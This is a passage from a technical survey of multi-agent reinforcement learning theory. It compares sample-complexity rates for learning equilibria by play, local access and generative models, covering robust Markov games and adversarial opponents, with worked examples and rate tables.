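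SPoCMAR keeps a list of state-step pairs and, for each one, a joint policy that reaches it with probability at least p. These policies form a policy cover. Each stage of the algorithm works backward from step H. For step h, the players follow each cover policy for the first h − 1 steps, and then bandit learners, one per state and player, choose the actions. The algorithm assigns any pair not on the list the maximum value, H + 1 − h, to encourage the players to visit it.

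At the end of a stage, the learner plays its Markov policy to see which states it reaches. If the policy reaches an unlisted pair often enough, the learner adds the pair to the list, with this policy as its cover, and starts a new stage. Otherwise the learner returns the policy.

The returned policy is an approximate CCE of an altered game, in which players who reach an unlisted pair receive the maximum reward from then on. Deviating is worth at least as much in the altered game as in the real one. The policy rarely reaches an unlisted pair, so its value is nearly the same in both games. Therefore, no player can gain much by deviating from it in the real game.

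SPoCMAR needs at most about

H¹⁰S³ · max A_i/ε³ episodes.

Two factors of S arise because there can be about HS stages and the players run through up to S cover policies at each step. The third factor of S and the extra 1/ε arise because p has to shrink with ε/S to keep the effect of the unlisted rare states small. In a game with 100 states, ten steps, ten actions per player and ε = 1, the rate gives 10¹⁷ episodes, compared with 10⁸ for V-learning.

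### Policy replay

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) independently improved the rate. Both use policy replay, in which the learner keeps its past policies but collects new data each time it learns a new policy.

In the version by Cui and colleagues, the learner also records how many episodes it played each policy. Each stage begins with the players learning a new Markov policy backward from step H, starting new bandit learners at each step h. In each episode, they draw a past policy in proportion to how often they played it, follow it for h − 1 steps, and let the bandit learners act at step h. Plain averages of the results, with bonuses added or subtracted, give an upper and a lower value for each state. If the two values at the start state differ by at most ε for every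 player, the learner returns the new policy.

Otherwise the players explore by playing the new policy until they have visited some state at some step about as often as they did during the learning phase, and then add the policy to the collection. The new policy tends to lead to states with little data because their upper values are high.

This separates exploration from learning an equilibrium. While the bandit learners at step h train, nothing they do affects which states come up at step h, because old policies choose the actions before it. The values for step h + 1 are already final. Only the other players' behaviour at step h still changes, and adversarial bandit algorithms can handle that. The learner can therefore weight all visits equally, and it needs only one mixture of policies per state.

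Both groups obtain a Markov CCE after about

H⁶S² · max A_i/ε² episodes,

which is HS times V-learning's rate. Cui and colleagues' proof shows where this factor comes from. The collection of past policies has to reach about H⁴SA/ε² episodes of play, a factor of H fewer than V-learning needs. But the players replay up to that many episodes for each of the H steps in each stage, and there are up to about HS stages, because a visit count can double only so many times.

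Replacing SPoCMAR's separate cover policies with one mixture removes the extra 1/ε because, as in Nash-VI, rare states add little to the average gap. Wang and colleagues first describe a version that adds a policy in every round and then replays all earlier ones. T rounds take on the order of T² episodes, so the total grows as 1/ε⁴. Updating the policy only when the amount of data has roughly doubled restores 1/ε².

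In Cui and colleagues' algorithm, the players need shared random numbers throughout training because the old policies they replay are coordinated, whereas V-learning needs a shared seed only after training. The algorithm also finds a Markov correlated equilibrium in H⁶S² · max A_i²/ε² episodes, the first such result to avoid the product of the action counts.

The table gives the rates for a general-sum CCE, measured in single transitions. The example uses ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, and omits constants and logarithms.

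| Method | Data | Output | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-FTRL | oracle | Markov | H⁴S · ΣA_i/ε² | 10⁸ |
| V-learning | play | history-dependent | H⁶S · max A_i/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Policy replay | play | Markov | H⁷S² · max A_i/ε² | 10¹² |
| SPoCMAR | play | Markov | H¹¹S³ · max A_i/ε³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Optimistic model-based learning | play | Markov | H⁵S² · ∏A_i/ε² | 10¹⁹ |

Policy replay needs fewer samples than the model-based method of Liu and colleagues only if the product of all players' action counts, excluding the player with the most actions, is greater than H². With H = 10 steps and ten actions per player, this requires at least four players.

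Policy replay needs H³S times as many samples as the lower bound, or 100,000 times in this example, while V-learning needs H² times as many. Neither group proves that a Markov CCE is harder to learn from play, and Wang and colleagues say the dependence on S should be improved. An oracle learner needs no extra samples to learn a Markov policy, so requiring a Markov policy makes the known advantage of an oracle much larger.

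### One draw for the whole episode

V-learning's players need a separate procedure to turn their training record into an equilibrium. They could skip it if drawing a single training episode at random and playing its policies from start to finish already gave an equilibrium. This gives an ε-CCE exactly when every player's average regret over training, measured against all deviations including those that depend on history, is at most ε.

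A repeated game shows why this is hard. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors for ten steps, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. They draw one symbol at random and both play it throughout, so they always tie and earn 5 each. A player who deviates can play rock at the first step, work out the other's symbol from the payoff, and win the remaining nine steps, for an average of 9.5. If the players instead draw a new symbol at every step, the deviator learns nothing useful and earns 5 on average.

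Drawing one of three symbols anew at each of ten steps is equivalent to making one draw from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. V-learning's redraws similarly hide the players' plans. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, show that its output is equivalent to one draw from at most K^(KHS+1) product policies. With K = 10⁸ training episodes, S = 100 states and H = 10 steps, that bound has about 800 billion digits.

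They then ask whether an equilibrium made of far fewer product policies can be found, and prove a lower bound for games with m + 1 players. The numbers of states, steps and actions per player are at most 2m⁶, and total rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner must return T product policies such that drawing one of them uniformly gives an (ε₀/10m)-CCE, for a constant ε₀. If T is more than 1 but less than e^(cm), for another constant c, the learner needs at least 2^Ω(m) queries.

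The bound holds even though the theorem's oracle returns exact probabilities and rewards instead of samples. The theorem puts no limit on computing time and lets the product policies depend on history. Since the oracle can simulate both play and local access, the bound applies to every form of access.

The proof builds a Markov game by repeating a one-shot game with m players and adding a player called the kibitzer, a Yiddish word for an onlooker who gives advice. At each step the kibitzer names another player and an action. The kibitzer earns what that player would have gained by switching to the action, and the named player loses the same amount. By watching the others during an episode, the kibitzer can work out which of the T policies they are following, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, and does so faster when T is small. The kibitzer then gains unless the others are close to a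 Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. A CCE that mixes few policies therefore reveals such an equilibrium, which can take exponentially many queries to find.

The theorem applies to players who learn independently, choosing their policies in each episode without shared random numbers, so in T episodes they play T product policies. If they make only polynomially many queries per episode, they need exponentially many episodes before every player's regret is small compared with T/m. The same bound applies to a central coordinator who picks a product policy for each episode.

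With few players, the number of queries is no longer a barrier, but computing time still is. Foster and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a low-regret sequence of Markov product policies for every two-player game, even if the game is known, unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. V-learning runs in polynomial time and plays such policies during training, so this result also rules out a low-regret guarantee for its training policies. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for history-dependent policies in three-player games, under a slightly stronger assumption.

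Two changes to the problem remove the obstacle. The first is to let the players share random numbers. They can then train with V-learning for T^(2/3) episodes and play its output for the rest, so their regret grows only as T^(2/3). The second is to count only Markov deviations. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a player whose choice depends only on the step cannot use what the first payoff revealed and earns 5 on average. In 2022, Liad Erez and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret against Markov deviations grows as T^(3/4), though it assumes the game is known. Foster and colleagues note that many applications use policies with memory, so this guarantee may be too weak.

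### Policies that ignore the step

Learning a stationary CCE in discounted games is PPAD-hard whatever kind of access the learner has. Anyone who knows a game can simulate an oracle for it, so they could use an efficient learner to compute a stationary CCE efficiently.

The proof in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* uses two-player games in which the players take turns. Only one player's action matters in each state, so coordination has no effect, and every stationary CCE yields a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds each step of a computation into such a game as a small group of states whose rewards force the right probabilities. If the equilibrium has to hold from every state, the problem is hard even at constant accuracy and a discount factor of ½. If it only has to hold from the game's starting distribution, hardness is proved unconditionally for accuracy of order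 1/S, while hardness at constant accuracy depends on an unproved conjecture called PCP for PPAD.

Letting the policy vary with the step avoids the problem. The learner can cut off the game after log(1/ε)/(1−γ) steps and treat it as a finite-horizon game, because later rewards hardly matter. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, with values scaled by 1 − γ, that is about 300 steps, so the players store about 300 tables instead of one.

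The turn-based proof left open whether finding a stationary CCE is hard only when it amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium. In July 2026, Farina and colleagues showed that it is also PPAD-complete in games where only one player, the controller, affects the transitions, even when each player has two actions. Both players affect the rewards in these games, so coordination can matter and a CCE need not yield a Nash equilibrium. As in the turn-based case, the hardness result for constant accuracy relies on the conjecture if the equilibrium only has to hold from the starting distribution.

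In the construction, the other player earns a reward for matching the controller's action, and the values of the next states push the controller toward nearly deterministic choices. These two incentives make the players' action probabilities encode the solution of a circuit problem, no matter how strongly the players coordinate.

A different kind of CCE is easy to compute in the same games. The players use a common seed to draw a pair of stationary policies once, then follow that pair forever. Efficient no-regret algorithms can find a mixture of such pairs because only the controller affects how often each state occurs. But the mixture is stable only against deviations to other stationary Markov policies, and the seed correlates the players' behaviour across states and repeated visits to the same state.

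## Where a separation is proved: large state spaces and robust games

The sample counts so far grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a game like Go, where the board has up to 3³⁶¹ positions. A learner in such a game has to generalise from the states it has seen, which requires some prior knowledge of the game's structure. Under some structural assumptions, theorists have proved that a learner needs far more samples when it plays the game than when it can query an oracle. They have proved the same for games in which the learned policy must withstand changes to the transition probabilities.

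Many of the proofs concern a single agent. They carry over to games by adding players whose actions have no effect, as with the lower bound for finite games. This works only if the assumption about the game's structure allows such players.

### Linear values with a clear best action

Suppose that each pair of a state and an action comes with d known numbers, its features φ(s, a), and that the best total reward a player can expect after that pair is a weighted sum of them:

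Q\*_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h.

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ_h. Weisz and colleagues proved in 2020 that, even with an oracle, some problems with exponentially many actions require a number of samples exponential in d. In their problems, the best action at the end of the episode beats the others by an exponentially small amount. This suggests also assuming that in every state the best action beats the second-best by at least a constant gap.

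With an oracle, the gap makes the problem easy. The learner starts at step H and samples about d pairs whose features point in sufficiently different directions. It uses these samples to estimate the weights, and then the value of every pair, including those it has never sampled. Once the errors are below half the gap, it knows the best action in every state. It then moves back to step H − 1 and tests about d pairs there, following the policy it has just found to the end. It repeats this until it reaches step 1. Errors do not build up because the policy for the later steps is exactly optimal.

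Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove that a learner that has to play can need exponentially many samples even when the optimal values are linear and the suboptimality gap is constant. For any such learner, there is a problem of this kind on which it needs 2^(c·min{d, H}) samples, for a constant c, to find a policy within 0.05 of the best with probability above 0.1.

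Their hard problem has m numbered rooms, an exit and m numbered actions, one of which is the key. Each number has its own d-dimensional unit vector, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular. An ordinary action j moves the player to room j with probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the exit, where nothing more can be earned. The key earns between 1/6 and 1/2 and also leads to the exit. In room j, action j earns 1/8 and ends the run. The best action in every room beats the second-best by at least 1/24.

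Before the last step, the rewards for ordinary actions don't depend on which action is the key. A learner can therefore learn about the key only by choosing it or by still being in a room at step H, where the rewards depend on the key's vector. With 30 steps and a million actions, the chance of still being in a room at step H is at most 1 in 2²⁹, about one in 537 million. The learner does better by trying actions until it finds the key, which takes hundreds of thousands of episodes.

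An oracle learner can query the rooms at step 30 directly. The reward there for action j is a known multiple of the inner product of j's vector and the key's vector, so each query gives one linear equation for the key's vector. The construction needs about 4,000 features for a million actions, so about 4,000 queries are enough.

Local access is almost as good as a generative model in this problem. A learner that can return to any visited state needs about six tries on average to survive each move, so it reaches step 30 after at most about 174 samples on average. It can then test about 4,000 different actions in the room it has reached. Playing is hard only because the learner must start again after every exit.

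The result requires the number of actions to grow exponentially with d. It does not hold when the transitions are deterministic, because play then needs only polynomially many samples. Wang, Wang and Kakade also give two conditions on the randomness of the problem under which play is efficient.

### Choosing the best policy from a class

In another approach, the learner assumes nothing about values. It receives a class Π of policies, for example all those a particular neural network can represent, and must find one nearly as good as the best in the class. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure the difficulty by the class's spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in Π can reach at any one step of any problem with deterministic transitions and rewards.

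Suppose there are two actions, ten steps and a million states per step, and each policy in Π chooses action 1 in exactly one state and action 0 everywhere else. The class contains ten million policies, but its spanning capacity is only 11, because at step 10 a policy has either left the all-zeros path at one of the nine earlier steps or is still on it and can choose either action.

A learner with local access can use this to test all the policies together. At the start, it samples a next state for each action that some policy would take, and it repeats this at every state it reaches through step 10. The resulting tree has at most 2 + 3 + ... + 11 = 65 transitions and contains a complete episode for every policy. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 4,000 trees, or 260,000 samples, are enough to estimate the values of all ten million policies to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

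Jia and colleagues prove in general that, with a generative model, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the spanning capacity, up to factors of H and the logarithm of the size of Π. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the capacity. Their algorithms for this setting use only local access.

A learner that plays sees one branch of a tree per episode. About H³/ε² episodes are still enough for the class in the example. But Jia and colleagues prove a separation between play and local access by constructing another class with bounded spanning capacity for which any learner that plays needs a superpolynomial number of samples. The separation disappears if transitions are deterministic, since the learner can then return to a state by repeating the actions that led there. Play is also efficient if the class has an additional structure that they call the sunflower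 property.

### When an oracle is not enough

A learner can query an oracle at any state, but it still has to find the relevant states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a version of the combination lock to prove that finding them can take exponentially many samples.

In the earlier lock, the players could see whether it was live or jammed. Now suppose the player sees only a camera image, and each image shows either a live lock or a jammed one but almost never appears twice. With 20 steps, the construction has about a million possible images of a live lock at each step and about a trillion of a jammed one. An oracle learner that picks an image at random finds a live lock about once in a million queries, and it can't tell from the image that it has found one.

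Their theorem shows that any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs 2^Ω(H) samples, even with a generative model. The bound holds even though the problem looks easy by the usual measures. It has low coverability, meaning that a single distribution over states gives every state at least half the probability that any policy in the class can give it, and the class is closed under policy improvement.

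Krishnamurthy and colleagues then show that starting episodes from a well-spread random state is not enough either if the class lacks this closure property. They add decoy states that no real episode reaches but that look like a live lock and have the opposite rewards at the end. Any fixed sequence of actions from a random start then earns a reward of 1 exactly half the time, so the results contain no information about the combination.

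A learner with both random starts and local access can solve these problems. It starts from a random image at the last step and tries each action there many times. At a live lock the right action always gives a reward, at a decoy the other action does, and at a jammed lock each gives a reward half the time. The learner can work out what the image shows from these rewards, then do the same for earlier steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that polynomially many samples are enough whenever a small number of hidden conditions generates the images and the random starts cover them well.

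Mhammedi and colleagues show that local access alone is also enough if coverability is low and the learner has a class of value functions that contains the optimal one. Their algorithm checks whether each candidate function's value for a state-action pair equals the reward plus the average value of the next state. Suppose the reward is 0 and the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. A candidate that correctly assigns 0.5 to the pair is off by 0.5 on every sample. A candidate that wrongly assigns 0.5 when the next state is always worth 1 is off by the same amount. The learner can distinguish the two by returning to the same state and sampling again, which it can rarely do by playing in a huge state space.

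The known algorithms for play avoid this difficulty by assuming more about the function class. This difference between known results does not prove that play needs more samples. The table summarises the single-agent results.

| What the learner knows | Play | Local access | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values are linear; exponentially many actions | exponential | exponential | exponential |
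| The same, with a constant gap | exponential | polynomial | polynomial |
| A policy class with bounded spanning capacity | superpolynomial for some classes | polynomial | polynomial |
| A policy class with low coverability | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| A value class that contains the optimal function, with low coverability | polynomial only under stronger assumptions | polynomial | polynomial |

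### Games with a linear structure for each player

Most work on large games assumes more than linear optimal values. In an independent linear Markov game, each player i has d features φ_i(s, a_i) of the state and their own action. For any policies of the other players, the expected rewards and transition probabilities after a_i, averaged over the others' actions, must be linear in those features. With a single set of features for joint actions, which would be simpler, d could grow with the number of joint actions. With separate features, an ordinary finite game corresponds to d = S · max A_i.

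With one active player, such a game is a problem with linear transitions, and an agent can learn it from play with polynomially many samples. The hard problem with rooms and a key lacks this structure, so its exponential lower bound does not apply here.

The groups led by Yuanhao Wang and Qiwen Cui, which introduced policy replay, also gave the first bounds for independent linear games in 2023. Wang's group explored actions uniformly at random, so its bound has a factor of A⁵, where A is the largest action count. Cui's group kept policies fixed over many episodes so that each player faced an almost stationary problem, and its bound grows as 1/ε⁴. With five players and ten steps, the second bound is smaller than the first if the players have at least 13 actions at ε = 1, or at least 31 at ε = 0.1.

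Dai, Cui and Du (2024), in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, avoid both problems. Policy replay uses an upper bound on the current policy's equilibrium gap to decide when to improve the policy. Earlier proofs required that bound to be a fixed number. Dai and colleagues show that a random estimate is enough if it rarely falls below the true gap and is small on average. They also use action-dependent bonuses to cover occasional extreme errors in the estimates. Their rate does not depend polynomially on A, but it does depend on the logarithm of the number of states.

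Fan and colleagues use local access. Each player keeps a core set of state-action pairs whose features are varied enough to predict values in similar states, and learns with FTRL on that set. If the players reach a state that the core sets do not cover, they add pairs from that state and restart learning. The number of restarts is limited because there are only d feature directions to cover. The same analysis gives a better bound for a generative model.

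The table gives the rates for a CCE, with an example of 20 features, five players with ten actions each, ten steps, a million states and ε = 1, ignoring constants and most logarithms.

| Result | Access | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's group, 2023 | play | d⁴H⁶m²A⁵/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cui's group, 2023 | play | d⁴H¹⁰m⁴/ε⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Dai and colleagues | play | d⁵H⁶m⁴ log S/ε² | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
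| Fan and colleagues | local | d²H⁶m² log S/ε² | 10¹¹ |
| Fan and colleagues | generative | dH⁶m² log S/ε² | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Lower bound | any | dH⁴/ε² | 2 × 10⁵ |

The rates for play probably count episodes, so counting single transitions would add another factor of H. Dai and colleagues quote policy replay's rate for finite games as H⁶S²A/ε², which is its number of episodes. Fan and colleagues give two versions of the rate for a generative model. The table uses the larger one, and the smaller has H⁵m in place of H⁶m².

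In the example, the best bound for play is 200,000 times the bound for local access, but no one has proved that play requires more samples in these games. The upper bounds are very loose, as finite games show. With 100 states and ten actions for each of five players, Fan and colleagues' rate for local access is about 100,000 times larger than V-learning's rate for play. Even policy replay, which returns a Markov policy as their method does, has a rate for play about 100 times smaller than theirs.

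### A pit that no one falls into

Players often learn in a simulator or test environment that differs from the one where they will use the policy. In a robust Markov game, each player therefore judges a policy by its worst expected reward over all games whose transition probabilities are close to those of the nominal game, the one the learner samples from. The usual measure of closeness is total variation, which lets an adversary move up to a fraction R of the probability from some next states to others at every step, state and joint action. In a robust equilibrium, no player can improve their own worst case by deviating.

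For robust games with finitely many states, there is a proved separation between play and a generative model, which a small example shows. The game has three steps and two states, a room and a pit. Player 1 earns 1 for being in the room at step 3, player 2 has no influence, and play starts in the room. In the nominal game, a player in the room always stays there. The pit has two levers: one leads back to the room and the other does nothing. Let R = 0.1.

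At step 2, the room is worth 0.9, since the adversary can move 0.1 of the probability to the pit. The pit is also worth 0.9 if the player pulls the right lever, and 0 otherwise. The value at step 1 is therefore 0.9 for a policy that pulls the right lever in the pit, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for one that pulls the wrong lever, and 0.855 for one that picks a lever at random.

The learner plays only the nominal game, in which no one ever falls into the pit, so even after a million episodes it has no information about which lever works. Whatever policy it chooses, its gap is at least 0.045 in one of the two possible games, so it cannot find a robust ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.045. An oracle learner can find out which lever works with a single query. Local access does not help, because the learner never enters the pit.

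The pit would not matter in the ordinary version of this game, but in the robust version a state can matter even if play cannot reach it.

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, prove a general result of this kind. They construct a robust game with total variation sets in which the expected regret of any algorithm that plays for K episodes is at least of order

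R · K · min{H, ∏A_i}.

Since this grows in proportion to K, the average gap never falls to zero. Miao Lu and colleagues had proved the corresponding single-agent result in 2024.

Farhat and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(K∏A_i) for games in which the adversary cannot send players to states that are unreachable in the nominal game. They present it as evidence that the number of joint actions makes learning harder through interaction in a way that it does not under other forms of access. But the bound concerns Nash equilibria, and Wang, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, points out that learning those can take exponentially many samples even in ordinary games. This leaves the linear bound as the only one that separates interaction from a generative model.

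### Robust learning with a generative model

With an oracle, robustness can make learning cheaper. Jiao and Li proved in 2024 that an algorithm based on Q-FTRL finds a robust CCE from about

H³S ΣA_i · min{H, 1/R} / ε² samples.

For R below 1/H, this is the same as Q-FTRL's rate for ordinary games. With 100 steps and R = 0.1, it is ten times smaller, because the adversary can send every player to the worst state with probability R at each step, whatever they did before. An advantage from being in a better state therefore lasts about 1/R steps on average, and values in different states differ by at most about 1/R instead of H.

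According to Wang, the formula covers only contamination sets, where the next state is the worst one with probability R and otherwise comes from the nominal game. The formula is often quoted without this condition. For example, Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, call it minimax optimal without naming the type of uncertainty. For contamination sets, the robust value is (1 − R) times the nominal average plus R times the lowest value. This is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single sample gives the unbiased estimate that Q-FTRL requires.

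With total variation sets, the adversary takes probability from the best next states first, and linearity fails. Wang gives an example with R = ½ and two next states worth 0 and 1. The other player picks one of two actions with equal probability, and each action leads with certainty to a different state. The adversary can halve the value of the good outcome, so the two robust values are 0 and ½, and their average is ¼. But if the learner pools its samples across the two actions, it sees each state half the time. The adversary can then move all the probability on the good state to the bad one, which makes the pooled estimate 0.

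*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by sampling every joint action equally often, as in the plug-in method. Its rate has the product ∏A_i in place of the sum. Wang's algorithm samples only the joint actions that the players' current policies choose, but queries each one n times in a row. Each player computes the robust value for that batch, with an error of at most the range of the next-step values divided by 2√n. The number of rounds and the batch size both grow as 1/ε², so the total grows as 1/ε⁴.

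The table uses 100 states, ten steps, ten players with ten actions each, R = 0.1 and ε = 1. D stands for min{H, 1/R}.

| Result | Access | Uncertainty | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Li | generative | contamination | H³SD · ΣA_i/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Shi and colleagues | generative | total variation | H³SD · ∏A_i/ε² | 10¹⁶ |
| Wang | generative | total variation | H⁵SD⁴ · max A_i/ε⁴ | 10¹² |
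| Farhat and colleagues | play | total variation, with failure states | H³SD · ∏A_i/ε² | 10¹⁶ |

Wang's bound is smaller than that of Shi and colleagues only if the product of the players' action counts, excluding the largest, exceeds H²D³/ε². With these values, that requires at least seven players.

### Assumptions that make play possible

The last row of the table gives the bound for MORNAVI, an algorithm by Farhat and colleagues that explores with a learned model. It resembles Nash-VI but uses robust values. It matches the rate of the plug-in method with an oracle, despite the lower bound, because they assume that each player has failure states. A player earns nothing in a failure state and can never leave it in the nominal game. The adversary can do nothing worse than send the player there, and the learner can assign that outcome a value of zero without observing it. The assumption doesn't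 hold when a player can recover from failure, such as a robot that falls into a pit and can climb out.

The bonus as printed is also too large to give the theorem's stated regret. After N visits it contains a term of order H²S/√N, and these terms sum to about H^1.5 S times the stated regret, or 3,000 times in this example. The stated rate needs that term to shrink as 1/N, as it does in Nash-VI.

When uncertainty sets are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, the adversary can only change the probabilities of next states that can occur in the nominal game, so it cannot add a transition to a pit. But it can make rare transitions much more likely. If the nominal game leads to the pit once in 10,000 episodes, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 can raise that probability to about 2.3%, while the learner still sees the pit at the original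 rate. Farhat and colleagues' bound for this case does not require failure states, but it contains the factor e^(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps. They note that the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability can replace this factor.

Other papers restrict the adversary or the class of games:

- **A small radius.** Shaocong Ma and colleagues adapted V-learning in 2023, with a number of episodes that depends on the largest action count instead of the product. They assume an accurate estimator of the robust value and, according to Zheng and Lin, a radius of at most ε/(SH²) or p_min/H, whichever is larger, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. With 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, ε/(SH²) is 0.0001. An adversary this weak can change a player's total reward by at most H²R = 0.01, so an ordinary equilibrium is already almost as good as a robust one.
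- **A zero minimum.** Zheng and Lin study games with linear structure and assume that the lowest robust value is always zero, which plays the same role as failure states. Their features describe joint actions, so in a finite game their bound contains the product of the action counts.

Gai and Shi take a different approach in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*. They consider learning from the nominal game alone ill-posed, so they let the learner sample from perturbed games as well. The learner submits a value estimate for each state, and the environment moves the players according to the worst transitions for those estimates. The learner does not know the true robust values, so it submits estimates that are probably too low. In the example, the adversary would drop the players into the pit in a tenth of the episodes, and they would soon find the right lever.

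Such an environment is closer to a simulator than to ordinary play, because it must find the worst transitions in the uncertainty set, which requires knowing the nominal probabilities. Gai and Shi have in mind setups that deliberately generate difficult conditions for training robots and self-driving cars.

Their regret over T rounds is of order H²d · max A_i · √T, which gives a robust ε-CCE after H⁴d² · max A_i²/ε² rounds. Each round takes about mHT² trajectories, because the algorithm runs T iterations and in each one collects about T trajectories for every player and step. The total is therefore about mHT³ trajectories. With 20 features, ten steps, five players, ten actions each and ε = 1, T is 4 × 10⁸ and the total is about 3 × 10²⁷. Their bound for a generative model is H⁹d³/ε⁴, or 8 × 10¹² samples for the same game. Both results use a weaker adversary, who perturbs the transitions only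 after averaging over the other players' actions, so the problem with pooled samples does not arise.

Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, return to learning from nominal play and allow general classes of value functions. They assume that the worst-case transitions never lead outside the states the learner can observe, and that the ratio of how often any situation arises under the worst case to how often it arises in the learner's data is bounded by a constant. In the pit example, that ratio is infinite. To get broader data, one player sometimes switches to a best response to the other's policy.

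Under these assumptions, the regret grows as √K in the best case and as K^(2/3) if the best responses are the only source of coverage. The regret compares the reward with the robust value of the game, so, like the regret in the posterior-sampling result of Yueh and colleagues, it does not bound the equilibrium gap. Zhou and Wei acknowledge this and leave convergence to an equilibrium as an open question.

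In their experiment on a small game with linear structure, the estimated gap after 5,000 episodes was 0.007 with the best responses and 0.064 without them. But the players earned a higher average reward without them (0.288 against 0.239).

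## Opponents outside the learner's control, and the use of simulators in practice

Almost every rate so far for learning by interaction assumes self-play, where one algorithm controls all the players, but a driver on a public road or a trader in a market controls only one. Such a learner cannot ask the others to help it test a joint action, may not see what they do, and must cope if their behaviour changes. Its mistakes during learning also matter, so theorists judge it by its regret over all K episodes instead of by the quality of a final policy. Whether low regret is possible depends on the benchmark used to define it.

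### What to compare a single player with

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in the first half of the episodes and paper in the second half. A player who always chose paper would win every game in the first half and tie every game in the second, for an average of 0.75. A player who mixes the three symbols evenly averages 0.5. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, use this opponent to argue for a demanding benchmark, the best fixed policy in hindsight:

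external regret = max over μ of Σ_k [ V^{μ,ν_k} − V^{μ_k,ν_k} ].

Here μ_k and ν_k are the policies of the learner and the opponent in episode k, and V is the learner's expected total reward. A weaker benchmark is the value of the game V\*, the most that the learner can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

Nash-value regret = Σ_k [ V\* − V^{μ_k,ν_k} ].

The player who mixes evenly has no Nash-value regret but an external regret of K/4.

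In the door game, V\* is 0.4 for player 1, because the other player can keep the door shut. If the other player instead always pushes and takes the small sack, player 1 could earn ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6 by pushing and taking the large sack. Against this player, waiting in every episode gives player 1 no Nash-value regret but an external regret of 0.2 per episode.

### Secrets in the opponent's policy

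Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions may need exponentially many episodes to compete with the best fixed policy. For any H of at least 2 and any K, there is a game with at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent in which every algorithm has an external regret of at least order

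min{ √(2^H K), K }.

The regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes K until K reaches about 2^H, which is about a million when H = 20 steps and 10¹⁵ when H = 50.

Their hard game is a combination lock. At each step, the learner sees a red or a green light and presses a red or a green button. A fixed secret rule for each step determines whether the correct button matches the light. In each episode, the opponent picks at random which colour a live lock shows at each step, and a jammed lock shows the other colour. The light is red half the time either way, so the learner can find out whether the lock stayed live only from the final reward. In the earlier ten-step lock, 30 episodes were enough because the players could see it jam, but here the learner has to guess the whole combination at once.

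Learning can remain hard even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin consider an opponent with one fixed policy that depends on the history of the episode, in a game where the opponent's action determines the next state. Such an opponent can simulate a combination lock by remembering whether all the learner's actions so far were correct, choosing random next states, and revealing the result only at the end. The learner therefore learns nothing from the opponent's actions until the last step. The external regret is at least of order min{K, 2^H}, even though the game has a constant number of states and actions. If the opponent instead picks one of H Markov policies at random before each episode, the regret is at least of order min{K, 2^H}/H.

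*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* describes low external regret as well established when the opponent's actions are visible, but the results it cites bound regret against the value of the game. Liu, Wang and Jin prove that low external regret is impossible in that setting unless K is exponential in H.

In both constructions, the rules of the game are simple and the opponent's policy contains the secret, so even an exact simulator of the game would not help the learner unless it also simulated the opponent.

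The learner can do much better if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, because it can then estimate the return each of its own policies would have had in that episode. The algorithm of Liu, Wang and Jin does this for every deterministic Markov policy and shifts probability toward those with the highest total estimates. The number of such policies is exponential in SH, but the regret depends on this number only through its logarithm and is of order √(H⁴S²AK), where A counts joint actions. The algorithm takes exponential time, which is probably unavoidable. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than K unless all NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws its policies from a small known set.

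Even when the opponent's policies are revealed, the learner can have large regret if the benchmark includes policies with memory. For example, suppose a game has one state, two actions and 30 steps, and the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's last action and nothing otherwise. In each episode, the opponent follows a new random sequence of 30 actions. The learner matches the last action half the time, so it earns about 500 in 1,000 episodes. But the first 29 actions almost certainly never repeat, so a policy chosen with knowledge of all the sequences could recognise each one in time to match its last action, and earn 1,000. The regret is about 500 even though past episodes could not help the learner predict later ones, which suggests that this benchmark is too demanding.

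### Competing with the value of the game

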